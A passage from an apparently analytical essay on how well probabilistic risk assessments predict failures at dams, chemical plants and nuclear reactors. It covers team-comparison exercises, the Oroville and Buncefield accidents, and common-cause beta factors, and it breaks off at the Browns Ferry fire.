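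Deadwood's largest figure is an annual probability of 0.0226 that an abutment, the rock supporting one end of the dam, would move or fail. That may be a mistake, since Tatalovich's table of expected deaths lists an event probability of 0.001 for the same dam under normal loads. The dam had stood for 65 years before its assessment, but this is weak evidence of a mistake, because at 0.0226 a year it would still have had a 23% chance of lasting that long.

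The averages are also flawed because each estimate covers only one path through an event tree. A dam may have several paths for the same failure mode, and the historical rate covers all of them. Adding up the paths for each dam gives a fairer comparison. For the thirteen dams with itemised figures, the totals run from 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year at Nambe Falls to 0.03 at Deadwood, with a median of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. These totals are probably somewhat low, because Tatalovich listed only the mildest load considered for many floods and earthquakes.

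The median estimate is a third of the rate for all western dams (3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per dam-year) but close to the benchmark for large, mature dams. The benchmark is the better comparison because all 16 dams were more than 20 years old. Von Thun's record includes failures of new dams, while the assessments left out the first five years. The record also includes many small, old dams, and 19 of its 47 overtopping failures happened at earth dams less than 50 feet high and completed before 1930. Reclamation's dams had one failure in 13,910 dam-years. At the rate for all western dams, the expected number of failures would have been 4.6, and the chance of one or none would have been about 6%.

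Selection could bias the comparison the other way. Tatalovich does not explain how Reclamation chose the 16 dams, but some were already suspected of having problems. Engineers assessed Avalon Dam in New Mexico, for example, while studying how to correct its problems. Its estimates make up 79% of the overtopping average and 58% of the piping average. If Reclamation picked its worst dams first, their estimates should have been higher than those for a typical dam of their age, so a median near the ordinary rate would suggest that the teams were too optimistic.

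The evidence for individual failure modes is weaker still. The historical rates for sliding and earthquakes are each based on two failures, and the assessed average for sliding is based on five estimates. The comparison suggests only that the typical total was about the right order of magnitude. It cannot establish whether the teams were right to rate Deadwood more than a thousand times as dangerous as Nambe Falls. The accuracy of individual ratings matters because Reclamation used the figures to choose which dams to repair. Its 1997 guidelines called for at least long-term risk reduction when a dam's total exceeded 10⁻⁴ a year. Seven of the 13 totals exceed that level, three of them by less than 50%.

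### Several teams, one dam

Tatalovich's data mix real differences between dams with differences between the teams that assessed them. In 2011 a committee of the International Commission on Large Dams separated the two by giving eight teams the same problem. Each had to calculate the probability that an 80-metre concrete dam would slide along its foundation at various reservoir levels. The organisers supplied an unusually large set of data on the strength of the contact between concrete and rock.

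The teams disagreed even before they calculated any probabilities. Some used the same simple model and strength values but still got different safety factors (the ratio of the forces resisting a slide to those driving it). Their statistical choices added to the differences. Teams that used a bell curve for the coefficient of friction tended to get higher failure probabilities than those that used one for the friction angle, although the coefficient is the tangent of the angle. Teams also had to decide where to cut off the lower end of the curve, which sets the weakest foundation the calculation allows.

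The estimates differed most when water rose above the top of the dam. Teams that treated the dam as a rigid block put the probability of sliding below 1%, while a finite-element model, which divides the structure into many small deformable pieces, gave a probability close to 100%.

A second exercise, in 2015, concerned a 16-metre earth dam whose downstream slope might give way. Estimates of its annual failure probability ranged from 0.004 to 0.18, a factor of 44. Two teams used the same software, geometry and random variables, yet got very different relations between water level and failure. The organisers had deliberately altered the strength and flood data to make failure more likely, which reduced the computing needed. The estimates therefore don't apply to the real dam that inspired the problem, but their spread shows how much teams can disagree when analysing the same problem.

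In a 2013 exercise, teams estimated the harm from a dam failure above a city. Most predicted about 2,000 deaths, and one predicted nearly 4,000. Their estimates of direct economic damage ranged from $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. The teams agreed more closely on deaths than other teams had on the chance of failure.

In all three exercises the organisers had already chosen what to analyse. A team assessing a real dam must also choose the failure modes and often has few strength measurements, so estimates for real dams could vary more. However, dam agencies have their experts discuss the evidence and seek a consensus, which may narrow the range of estimates without making them more accurate.

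### The Oroville spillways

Oroville Dam in California is the tallest in the United States. On 7 February 2017, part of its main spillway, a steep concrete chute, broke up while the dam's owner, the state's Department of Water Resources, was releasing water down it. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that the flow was far below both the spillway's design capacity and some past releases.

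The Independent Forensic Team (2018) concluded that fast-moving water had entered cracks and joints in the chute and lifted a slab, and that the flow had then eroded the weak rock beneath. Operators limited further releases, partly because debris in the river threatened to flood the power station. The lake rose until it flowed over the emergency spillway, a concrete weir above a bare hillside, for the first time in almost 50 years. The water over the weir was only 1.6 feet (half a metre) deep, but it rapidly eroded the hillside back towards the weir. Officials ordered nearly 190,000 people to leave. The dam held and nobody died, but response and repairs cost more than $1 billion.

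The weaknesses in the Oroville spillway dated from its construction, and some were documented at the time. *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) traces the cracks in the chute to drainpipes that protruded into the slab and reduced its thickness from at least 15 inches to 7 or less. Inspectors saw cracks above the drains within a month of the concrete being laid. Construction records described soil-like material under the part that later failed. The specifications required the builders to dig out this material and replace it with concrete, but the builders laid the chute over it.

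Hendron and colleagues differ from the forensic team on how the failure began. They think leaking water slowly washed out the soil until the slab sank perhaps a few inches. The flow would then have struck the raised edge of the next slab and forced water underneath at high pressure. The forensic team considered this less likely than uplift alone, while Hendron and colleagues call it equally plausible.

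Reviewers had considered a spillway failure before 2017. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates nonfederal hydroelectric dams, had required failure-mode reviews every five years. KQED reported that reviewers in 2014 declined to study 31 possible failure modes further, including two spillway failures. It also reported that they had apparently relied on inaccurate or incomplete information from the owner about the spillways and the rock below them.

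The definition of failure also narrowed the review. France and colleagues report that an earlier team had identified a failure of the chute but dropped it, judging that it would probably not release the reservoir. They accept that this judgment may have been correct. But when the chute broke, the operators lost their main means of controlling the lake, which led to the use of the emergency spillway.

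Outside groups had also warned, while the dam's operating licence was being renewed in the early to mid-2000s, that the hillside below that spillway might erode. FERC asked the owner to investigate, and after a very brief review a 2005 memorandum concluded that the bedrock "will not erode". The forensic team found that geology reports had documented the poor rock, but that every later review had described it as good.

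The original designers had expected the emergency spillway to operate about once in 800 years, and their advisers agreed to leave the hillside unprotected. Suppose the main spillway had a 1% chance each year of failing when the lake was high, and each failure sent water over the emergency spillway. Those failures alone would have put the emergency spillway into use once a century, eight times as often as the designers expected. Treating the two spillways as separate problems hid this possibility.

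The reviewers in FERC's process sorted failure modes into categories instead of calculating their probabilities. Oroville therefore tests the list of failure modes on which every dam PRA depends, but not a numerical estimate. The reviewers had thought of the first step in the accident and removed it from the list, so a later calculation based on that list would have left it out.

The forensic team found no single root cause. It blamed a "long-term systemic failure" by the owner, regulators and the wider industry to recognise the weaknesses, and concluded that more frequent inspections would not always be enough. It called for periodic reviews of a dam's original design and construction, based on complete records, and for a critical comparison of failure-mode analysis with other industries' methods.

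### Changes after Oroville

The California Department of Water Resources later carried out a new risk analysis of the whole Oroville complex, covering the chute and emergency spillway as well as the dam, power station and outlets. The department uses such results to decide where to investigate further and what to repair.

FERC published interim guidance on risk-based decisions in 2016, the year before the Oroville incident. Dupuis and colleagues report that safety assessment of the dams FERC regulates is now moving from fixed standards towards risk estimates, partly because of experts' recommendations after the incident.

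Congress ordered the outside review by France and colleagues, which covered Reclamation, FERC and the US Army Corps of Engineers. The reviewers supported the agencies' use of risk estimates but asked them to include events that do serious harm without releasing a reservoir, and to set clearer rules for excluding failure modes. They also found that the agencies generally treated uncertain events as independent. They recommended that the agencies collect and analyse precursors, as the NRC does for reactors, and use the results to correct probabilities based on expert judgment. Dams have many more precursors than failures. In Von Thun's record, sliding caused 24 accidents and only two failures.

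## Chemical plant estimates and the accident record

Unlike dams, chemical plants consist largely of standard parts, such as tanks, pipes and hoses. Analysts can therefore start from a generic failure frequency, which is a standard failure rate for a type of equipment, instead of data from the plant itself. Their PRAs then estimate how likely a leak is to kill someone at each point around the site.

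### From a leak to a line on a map

Several European teams have used a generic frequency of 10⁻⁷ ruptures per metre of pipe per year. At that rate, a 10-metre ammonia pipe in use for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year would be expected to rupture 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. The analyst then calculates how fast the ammonia would escape, how much would evaporate and how far the wind would carry the cloud. For a flammable substance, the analyst also estimates the chance that the cloud ignites. A probit function then converts the dose a person receives into a probability of death.

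If the wind blows towards a house 10% of the time, and the cloud then has a 50% chance of killing someone outdoors there, the pipe adds 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year to the risk at that house. Analysts add up the contributions of every pipe, tank and hose to get the individual risk, the annual probability that an accident kills a person who stays at that spot all the time. They draw contours through points of equal individual risk. They also calculate societal risk, the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people.

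Dutch law uses these results directly. It sets the acceptable level of risk and restricts where houses may stand (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, 2013). *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives the Dutch limits on individual risk as 10⁻⁶ a year for new installations and 10⁻⁵ for existing ones. Dutch planners therefore need the absolute risk, not just a ranking of hazards. French planners instead used the distances at which a set of conceivable accidents would kill or seriously injure people, without calculating how often those accidents would happen.

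### Where the failure frequencies come from

Many generic frequencies are old, and some come from other industries. Lauridsen and colleagues list 18 data sources behind the seven analyses they compared. Some concern chemical sites, including British studies of Canvey Island from 1978 and 1981 and a 1982 Dutch study of six installations in the Rijnmond area. The list also includes a handbook for nuclear power stations, two for offshore equipment, and a 1974 survey of pressure vessels written with reactors in mind.

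*The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006) is a historical review of the credibility and validity of the failure frequencies behind Dutch planning decisions, and it sets out a way to revise them. The review came after the Dutch were already using the frequencies to decide where people could live, which is a sign of how little the frequencies had been tested.

To revise a failure frequency, analysts need to know how many accidents happened and how many tanks or pipes could have had one. HSE's *The major accident failure rates project*, a joint venture between Britain's safety regulator and Dutch researchers, examined whether analysts could use these two counts to update the generic rates. Accident counts have become easier to obtain in the Netherlands, where the Labour Inspectorate must investigate major accidents. Before this requirement, each update needed a costly special investigation,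 according to *Deriving Major Accident Failure Frequencies with a Storybuilder Analysis of Reportable Accidents* (2012).

An record without accidents sets only an upper limit on the accident rate. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, for example, found no relevant leaks or ruptures of gas piping in the Dutch industry's data. Several teams have used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ ruptures a year for a pressurised tank. If no ruptures occur in T tank-years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T, so supporting that figure would take six million tank-years without a rupture.

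Applying a failure frequency outside the industry it came from adds another error of unknown size. In *Reliability of Quantitative risk analysis through an industrial case study*, Attia and Sinha examined a widely used model for planning inspections by applying it to an offshore gas platform. The model's failure frequencies represented refineries and petrochemical plants, and its database did not cover offshore equipment.

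### Two European comparisons

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, organised the first large comparison of chemical PRAs. Between 1988 and 1990, eleven teams analysed the same ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, one company planned to analyse the plant twice with the same software, once quickly with default settings and once in detail. That design can separate the effect of the analyst's effort from that of the software. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed greatly, but that the exercise did not reveal the causes in enough detail.

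The second comparison, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and was designed to find those causes. Seven teams from regulators, consultancies, universities and research institutes analysed another ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks holding 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents and visited the plant once. Each team first looked for hazards in its own way, and then all seven analysed an agreed list of 11 accidents.

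Six teams calculated accident frequencies. In the first round, their answers for the same accident differed by a factor of 12 to about 25,000, depending on the accident. Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings about the plant. For one 10-inch pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and some counted only the hours when it was in use. The organisers then gave all the teams the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

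| Accident | First round, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | With common plant data, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch refrigerated pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pressurised pipe | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 |
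| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |

The common data brought the pipe estimates much closer together but did little to narrow the spread for the unloading arms. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as one to two orders of magnitude except for the truck's arm, but their figures also show gaps larger than that for the ship's arm and the truck's tank.

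One team's second estimate for a rupture of the truck's tank looks like a mistake. The team first multiplied 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ ruptures per tank-year by the fraction of the year that trucks spent on site, ten hours, which gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The agreed 15 hours should have raised this to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but the team's second estimate was 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, close to the rate for a tank that is on site all year. The team may have left the exposure time out of the calculation.

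The teams had a better reason to disagree about the truck's arm. One team considered four causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving while connected, a defective flange and a badly made connection. It found data only for the first and had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate was 40 times the lowest.

Some of the agreement was also weaker than it looked, because the estimates were not independent. With common plant data, three of the six teams gave exactly 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year for the rupture of a pressurised tank. All three had used the same generic frequency for each of the two tanks in service.

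### Distances around the plant

The teams disagreed about the harm from a leak as well as its frequency. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed its entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the surrounding concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. For an ammonia spill from a ship's tank onto water, the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

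| Result | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a concentration lethal to 1% of people, ship's tank | 65 m | 10,000 m | 154 |
| Same distance, pressurised tank | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| Average radius of the 10⁻⁵ individual risk contour | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
| Average radius of the 10⁻⁶ individual risk contour | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |
| Deaths in an accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

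The first two rows are for a light wind and stable air, which let a cloud travel far before it thins out. The contours combine all the accidents and weather conditions each team considered, and five teams produced comparable ones.

The teams' 10⁻⁶ contours differed much less than their frequencies because risk falls steeply with distance. If one team's frequencies were all ten times too low, the true 10⁻⁵ contour would lie where that team had drawn its 10⁻⁶ contour. This would increase the radius of the 10⁻⁵ contour by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.3 for four of the five teams, and from 125 to 925 metres for the fifth. Doubling the radius quadruples the land enclosed, so an error that looks modest on a map can affect many homes.

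Despite their disagreement, all the teams that calculated societal risk put the plant above the Dutch limit, so their results would have led to the same planning decision. The limit allows accidents that kill ten people at a frequency of up to 10⁻⁵ a year. The risk was far above it because the organisers had invented an unusually dense population nearby. At a site closer to the limit, the decision could have depended on which team did the analysis.

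### What the disagreement proves

With the same plant data, the teams' highest frequency estimate for the truck's unloading arm was 14,000 times their lowest. At least one team was therefore wrong by a factor of about 120 or more, whatever the true frequency, but the comparison doesn't show which. The highest estimate is far above the other five, but the team that produced it considered causes that others may have missed. The five lower estimates could all be too low, and choosing a middle estimate would not correct an omission that most of the teams shared.

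Accident records could settle the question. The teams assumed ten truck deliveries a year, so the highest estimate implies one break or disconnection in about 4,800 deliveries and the lowest implies one in 67 million. In a country with 100,000 similar deliveries a year, there would be 21 such accidents a year if the highest estimate were right and about one in 670 years if the lowest were. Even a rough national count would rule out at least one of these estimates.

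The spread may exaggerate how much analysts disagree in ordinary work. The teams could speak to the plant's staff only through the organisers, and Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues suspect in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that this caused an unusual number of misunderstandings. On the other hand, the agreed list of accidents removed one source of disagreement. Working separately, the teams had all found the most severe accidents, but each had also listed some that others had not.

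Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the range of the teams' best estimates. A reader who saw only one team's analysis could not have told from its published error range how widely the estimates varied.

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, use the European exercises to reject the claim that PRAs estimate total risk accurately enough for decisions. They report that estimates for the same outcome commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude and sometimes by six, and they argue that a method cannot be accurate if different people get very different answers from it. This is convincing for decisions near a limit. If a regulator allows 10⁻⁶ failures an hour and an analyst calculates 8 × 10⁻⁷, an error of just 25% could reverse the decision.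 The argument is less convincing when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the limit, as with the ammonia plant's societal risk.

Rae and colleagues also count a third European exercise as evidence, but it had a different design. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, asked national authorities to review an existing analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. This tests whether inspectors judge one PRA the same way, not whether analysts would produce the same PRA.

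### Few comparisons with real accidents

Researchers have seldom compared a chemical plant's estimated accident frequency with its later record. Rae and colleagues searched for studies that compared PRA estimates with outcomes and found only a few. These studies covered events frequent enough to count, typically subsystem failures, and the examples Rae and colleagues give come from reactors and the Space Shuttle. Goerlandt and colleagues found little research on validity in their 2017 review. They asked what validity means for a PRA, which features of an analysis can help validate it, and what evidence supports the claims people make for the method.

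A newer paper, *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, examined 151 papers published in the journal *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019 to see how often researchers try to validate their models at all. It found no relationship between the industry studied and how often researchers attempted validation, so the neglect of validation is not limited to the chemical industry.

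Operating records exist for some equipment, but analysts often use them to set the failure frequencies in their assessments. The ASSURANCE teams' sources, for example, included HSE's statistics on offshore leaks. A fair test would therefore need leak records from later years and a count of the equipment in use in those years. Analysts could test estimates for storage tank fires and offshore blowouts the same way.

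Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results*, regard failure rates, hazard identification and the definition of accident scenarios as among the weakest parts of a PRA. They report that companies are reluctant to share failure data for fear of publicity and legal trouble. They favour using 20 to 30 years of data on small leaks, alarms and shutdowns to estimate the frequency of rare disasters, much as the NRC uses precursors.

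New industries make better data more urgent. *Probabilistic models delivered by SAFEN and HICON* (Fossan, 2026) presents leak frequency models for hydrogen and ammonia facilities, and treats process equipment, storage tanks and transfer operations separately. The ASSURANCE teams disagreed most about transfer operations.

Researchers have tested two parts of a chemical PRA more directly, one of which is the list of hazards. Rae and colleagues describe a study in which Suokas and Pyy compared hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the accidents and incidents of the following years. The analyses had missed a significant share of what went wrong. They did best on physical failures and worst on management and design problems.

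The spread of a gas cloud can also be tested, because engineers can release ammonia deliberately and measure its concentration downwind. HSE (2022) presented a comparison of dispersion models with data from such experiments. Accuracy varied considerably between models, but most gave good predictions when the modellers supplied suitable inputs. An analyst assessing a future accident has to guess some of those inputs, such as the size of the hole. In *Exploring discrepancies between consequence analysis software*, Saturnino, Àgueda and colleagues (2025) were still investigating differences between programs for common types of leak.

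### Buncefield

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, shows what can happen when an assessment does not consider a severe enough outcome. Early on 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol. The tank's gauge stuck, so operators in the control room saw a steady level while the petrol kept rising. A separate switch meant to stop the flow when the tank was full also failed. More than 250,000 litres spilled over the top and formed a large cloud of vapour and droplets, which exploded. The blast and fires injured 43 people and destroyed much of the depot. Nobody died, partly because it was a Sunday and the neighbouring offices were almost empty.

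Analysts had foreseen both a spill and a fire. They knew that tanks could overflow, which is why this one had two safeguards. But the official investigation found that operators and regulators had treated a large pool fire, in which spilled fuel burns where it lies, as the worst credible accident at such a depot. British advice on building nearby was based on the same assumption. A pool fire mainly threatens people close to the fuel, whereas the explosion wrecked offices outside the fence.

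| Stage | What assessments assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A tank could overflow or leak | A tank overflowed |
| Safeguards | A gauge and an independent switch would prevent overfilling | Both failed |
| Worst outcome | A large pool fire | A vapour cloud explosion, followed by fires in more than 20 tanks |
| Strength of a blast in the open | Low | High enough to wreck nearby buildings |

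The omission was avoidable, because vapour clouds had already exploded at fuel depots in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, Naples in 1985 and Saint-Herblain, France, in 1991. The strength of the blast was harder to foresee, because existing models predicted a much weaker explosion in open air. Researchers later attributed the difference partly to trees and bushes that sped up the flame. Pasman and Rogers report that scientists now accept that a large flammable cloud can detonate under certain conditions.

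The planning advice for Buncefield assumed a worst case without calculating how often an explosion would occur. The accident, like Oroville, is therefore a test of which outcomes were considered, not of a numerical estimate.

### Common flaws and the case for ranking

Defenders of PRA often reply that such failures reflect poor analyses, not a poor method. That reply is useful only if a reviewer can identify a poor analysis beforehand. Rae and colleagues therefore compiled a list of 78 flaws from published criticism, standards, peer reviews and their own experience. They grouped the flaws into four levels, and an analysis reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws from the levels below.

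| Level | Number of flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | 12 | Missing sources, unstated scope, unclear methods |
| 2. Invalid | 36 | No human error, software faults or natural disasters; unrealistic trust in safeguards; results that exactly meet a target |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | 22 | False independence, poorly chosen data, uncertainty not carried through the calculation |
| 4. Accurate but open to challenge | 8 | Disputed data, or gaps in scientific knowledge |

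The ASSURANCE results contain several of these flaws, including ambiguous scenarios and disagreement over which data applied. Rae and colleagues give an example from their own experience, in which analysts estimated the probability of a mechanical containment system failing at 10⁻⁷². The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, which gives that figure if each bolt has a one-in-a-million probability of failing.

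The list is better evidence that these flaws occur than of how common or harmful they are. Rae and colleagues assigned the levels by judgement and call their scheme a hypothesis that still needs testing. They also found little evidence on how well experts detect flaws when reviewing assessments, although every standard they examined relies on expert review.

The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis defended PRA in 2004, but not its estimate of total risk. He argued that putting numbers on accidents helps engineers set priorities, combine knowledge from different fields, communicate, and find where they need more research. Rae and colleagues consider these benefits plausible but unproven, because nobody has run a controlled comparison with cheaper methods that use no numbers.

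ASSURANCE provides some support for the claim about priorities. Using the same plant data, all six teams that calculated frequencies ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, even though their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of 620. An engineer trying to prevent the most frequent large leak would have started in the same place with any of the six analyses.

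The six teams agreed on little beyond this, and named four different accidents as the second most likely. A ranking by frequency leaves out how many people each accident would kill, and the teams' estimates of harm varied widely too.

The seventh team used no probabilities and ranked the accidents by how many independent failures each required. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, whereas the other six teams had all ranked it least likely in the first round. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the seventh team's method, which counted safeguards without considering how strong each was. That explanation favours rough probabilities over none, but without an accident record it doesn't show which ranking was right.

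## Component failure rates and failures with a shared cause

The failure rates of pumps, valves and generators are among the best-tested inputs to a reactor PRA. The NRC has published failure probabilities for about 50 types of component and about 150 combinations of component and failure mode. For example, it gives separate figures for generators that fail to start and generators that start but later stop.

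NRC researchers compared the operating records of selected components with the values in earlier PRAs, including the NRC's 1990 study of five plants. Siu and colleagues report that the two generally agreed, allowing for uncertainty in both. One of these comparisons, *Component Performance Study* (Houghton and Hamzebee, 2000), covered pumps that run on the plant's steam and so can cool the reactor when electric pumps have no power. It used records of real emergencies as well as routine tests.

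The NRC also compared predicted and observed reliability for whole safety systems. The two were reasonably consistent for four of the five types of system, and the fifth had too little operating data to judge. This is a harder test than checking components individually, because it also tests how the analysts combined the component failure rates.

Rae and colleagues do not accept the NRC's reliability studies on their own as evidence that PRAs are accurate, because the agency feeds the observed failures back into its PRAs. Siu and colleagues find the agreement between predicted and observed component failure rates unsurprising, since analysts take the predicted rates from operating experience. They consider components approximately exchangeable, but reject that assumption for whole plants. The agreement therefore supports using past pump failures to predict future ones, but it doesn't show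 that a PRA's accident frequency is right.

A fairer test uses only data that the PRA's analysts did not have. Martz and Picard (1998), in *On comparing PRA results with operating experience*, proposed a way to measure how well a PRA fits such data from the same plant. The tester uses the PRA to calculate the probability of each possible number of failures, then checks whether the actual number was surprising. Suppose a PRA gives a generator a failure probability of exactly 0.01, and the generator then fails seven times in 200 starts. The chance of seven or more failures is about 0.4%, so the result is strong evidence against the PRA. If the PRA had given a wide distribution with a mean of 0.01, the chance could be about 8%. A wider distribution is therefore harder to disprove, but it gives the plant's owner less information.

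Estimates of how often initiating events occur have a less consistent record. In early PRAs, analysts often had to judge these frequencies, and Siu and colleagues report that the analysts' figures were higher than later statistical estimates. Such errors make the calculated accident frequency too high, which can hide an omission elsewhere in the same PRA.

### The beta factor

The original calculation for the example plant treated its two backup generators as independent. But two generators of the same type may share a design flaw, a batch of bad fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had already shown that such common-cause failures could matter to a plant's total risk.

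The simplest way to include them is the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that strike all the redundant components together. If each generator fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures at the same time. With p = 0.01 and β = 5%, the terms are 0.0005 and 0.00009, for a total of 0.00059. The accident frequency rises from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, although neither generator is less reliable.

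The error from ignoring shared causes grows with the number of generators.

| Generators, any one of which is enough | Chance that all fail if independent | With β = 1% | With β = 5% | With β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

With four generators and a beta factor of 5%, assuming the generators fail independently makes the result 50,000 times too low. Using a beta factor of 5% when the true value is 10% makes it only two times too low, so even a rough beta factor removes most of the error.

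Shared causes can also change which improvement looks best. When the generators were assumed to fail independently, adding a third made the example plant's accident frequency 100 times lower. With a beta factor of 5%, a third generator lowers the frequency by only 15%, so halving the chance that grid power is restored too late would lower it more. A steam-driven pump could also help more than a third generator, because fewer causes would disable it along with the two existing generators.

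### Estimating the share from thin data

Analysts estimate a beta factor by reading reports of past failures, deciding which ones had a shared cause, and dividing the number of component failures with a shared cause by the total number of component failures. St. Germain, of Idaho National Laboratory, describes how the laboratory collects and codes these reports for the NRC. The resulting data include a set on common-cause failures.

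Failures with a shared cause are few even in a large fleet. Suppose plants start a pair of generators together 10,000 times, each generator has a probability p = 0.01 of failing to start, and a fraction β = 5% of those failures have a shared cause. The plants should record about 200 generator failures, enough to estimate p to within about 15%, but only about five joint failures from a shared cause. If analysts found exactly five, the 95% interval for the true average would run from 1.6 to 11.7, which corresponds to a β between about 2% and 12%.

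Deciding what counts as a shared failure adds more uncertainty. Plants usually test their generators at different times, so a shared fault often appears as two failures some days apart. An analyst must judge whether both generators would have failed in a real emergency between the two tests. Sometimes the second generator has the same fault but still works, and the analyst must decide how much of a failure to count it as.

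Analysts get more data by pooling plants, which again assumes that the plants are exchangeable. That assumption is harder to defend for shared failures than for single ones, because shared failures often depend on how a particular plant arranges its equipment or schedules its maintenance. Mechanics who service both of a plant's generators on the same day could repeat a mistake that mechanics at a plant with staggered maintenance would catch.

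The beta-factor model also assumes that every shared failure disables the whole group. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, estimate how often a failure event involves one component, two, three and so on. Suppose 100 recorded events in groups of four generators consist of 94 single failures, three double, two triple and one that disabled all four. Of the 110 generator failures, 16 happened in shared events, so the beta factor is 14.5%. Assuming that every shared event disables all four generators gives a chance of losing all four of about 1.5 × 10⁻³. Counting only the event that actually disabled all four gives about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. The second estimate reflects the record better, but it depends on a single event.

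### Emergency power at American reactors

Recent American figures show how much shared failures limit the benefit of extra generators. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, used PRA models and industry component data to estimate how often emergency power would fail at 93 reactors. The estimates cover equipment failure to start and failure to supply power for a full 24 hours, but leave out operator errors and repairs.

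The last column of the table shows roughly how likely all the generators in a system would be to fail if their failures were independent. The calculation uses the square root of the 24-hour figure for two generators, about 0.054, as the failure probability of one generator, and raises it to the power of the number of generators in the system.

| Emergency power sources | Mean chance of failing to start | Mean chance of failing within 24 hours | 24-hour figure if independent |
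|---|---|---|---|
| One of two is enough | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| One of three is enough | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One of four or more is enough | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Going from two generators to four or more cuts the mean probability of failure by a factor of about seven, but the factor would be more than 300 if the generators failed independently. The gap is smaller for the medians, because a few high values raise the means, but the median for four or more generators is still about 15 times what it would be with independent failures. The generators themselves account for only part of the gap. The next largest contributors are cooling equipment and electrical parts such as switchboards, which several generators may share.

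These figures do not directly test the predicted rate of shared failures, because the models already contain assumptions about such failures. A direct test would take far too long. If each of the 93 reactors lost grid power 0.03 times a year, as in the example, the fleet would have about 2.8 losses a year. At Ma's overall average of 1.8 × 10⁻³ for the 24-hour figure, all emergency power would fail at a reactor somewhere in the fleet about once every 200 years.

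Ma found that the 24-hour figure improved over the latest ten years, while the chance of failing to start showed no significant trend. This is evidence that generators are becoming more reliable once running, but it doesn't show whether shared failures are becoming rarer, because the yearly calculations changed only the generators' own start, run and maintenance data.

### The Browns Ferry fire

A beta factor covers similar components that fail together, such as two generators, but not a pump, a valve and a control panel that fail together because their cables run through the same room. A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 exposed this kind of dependency.

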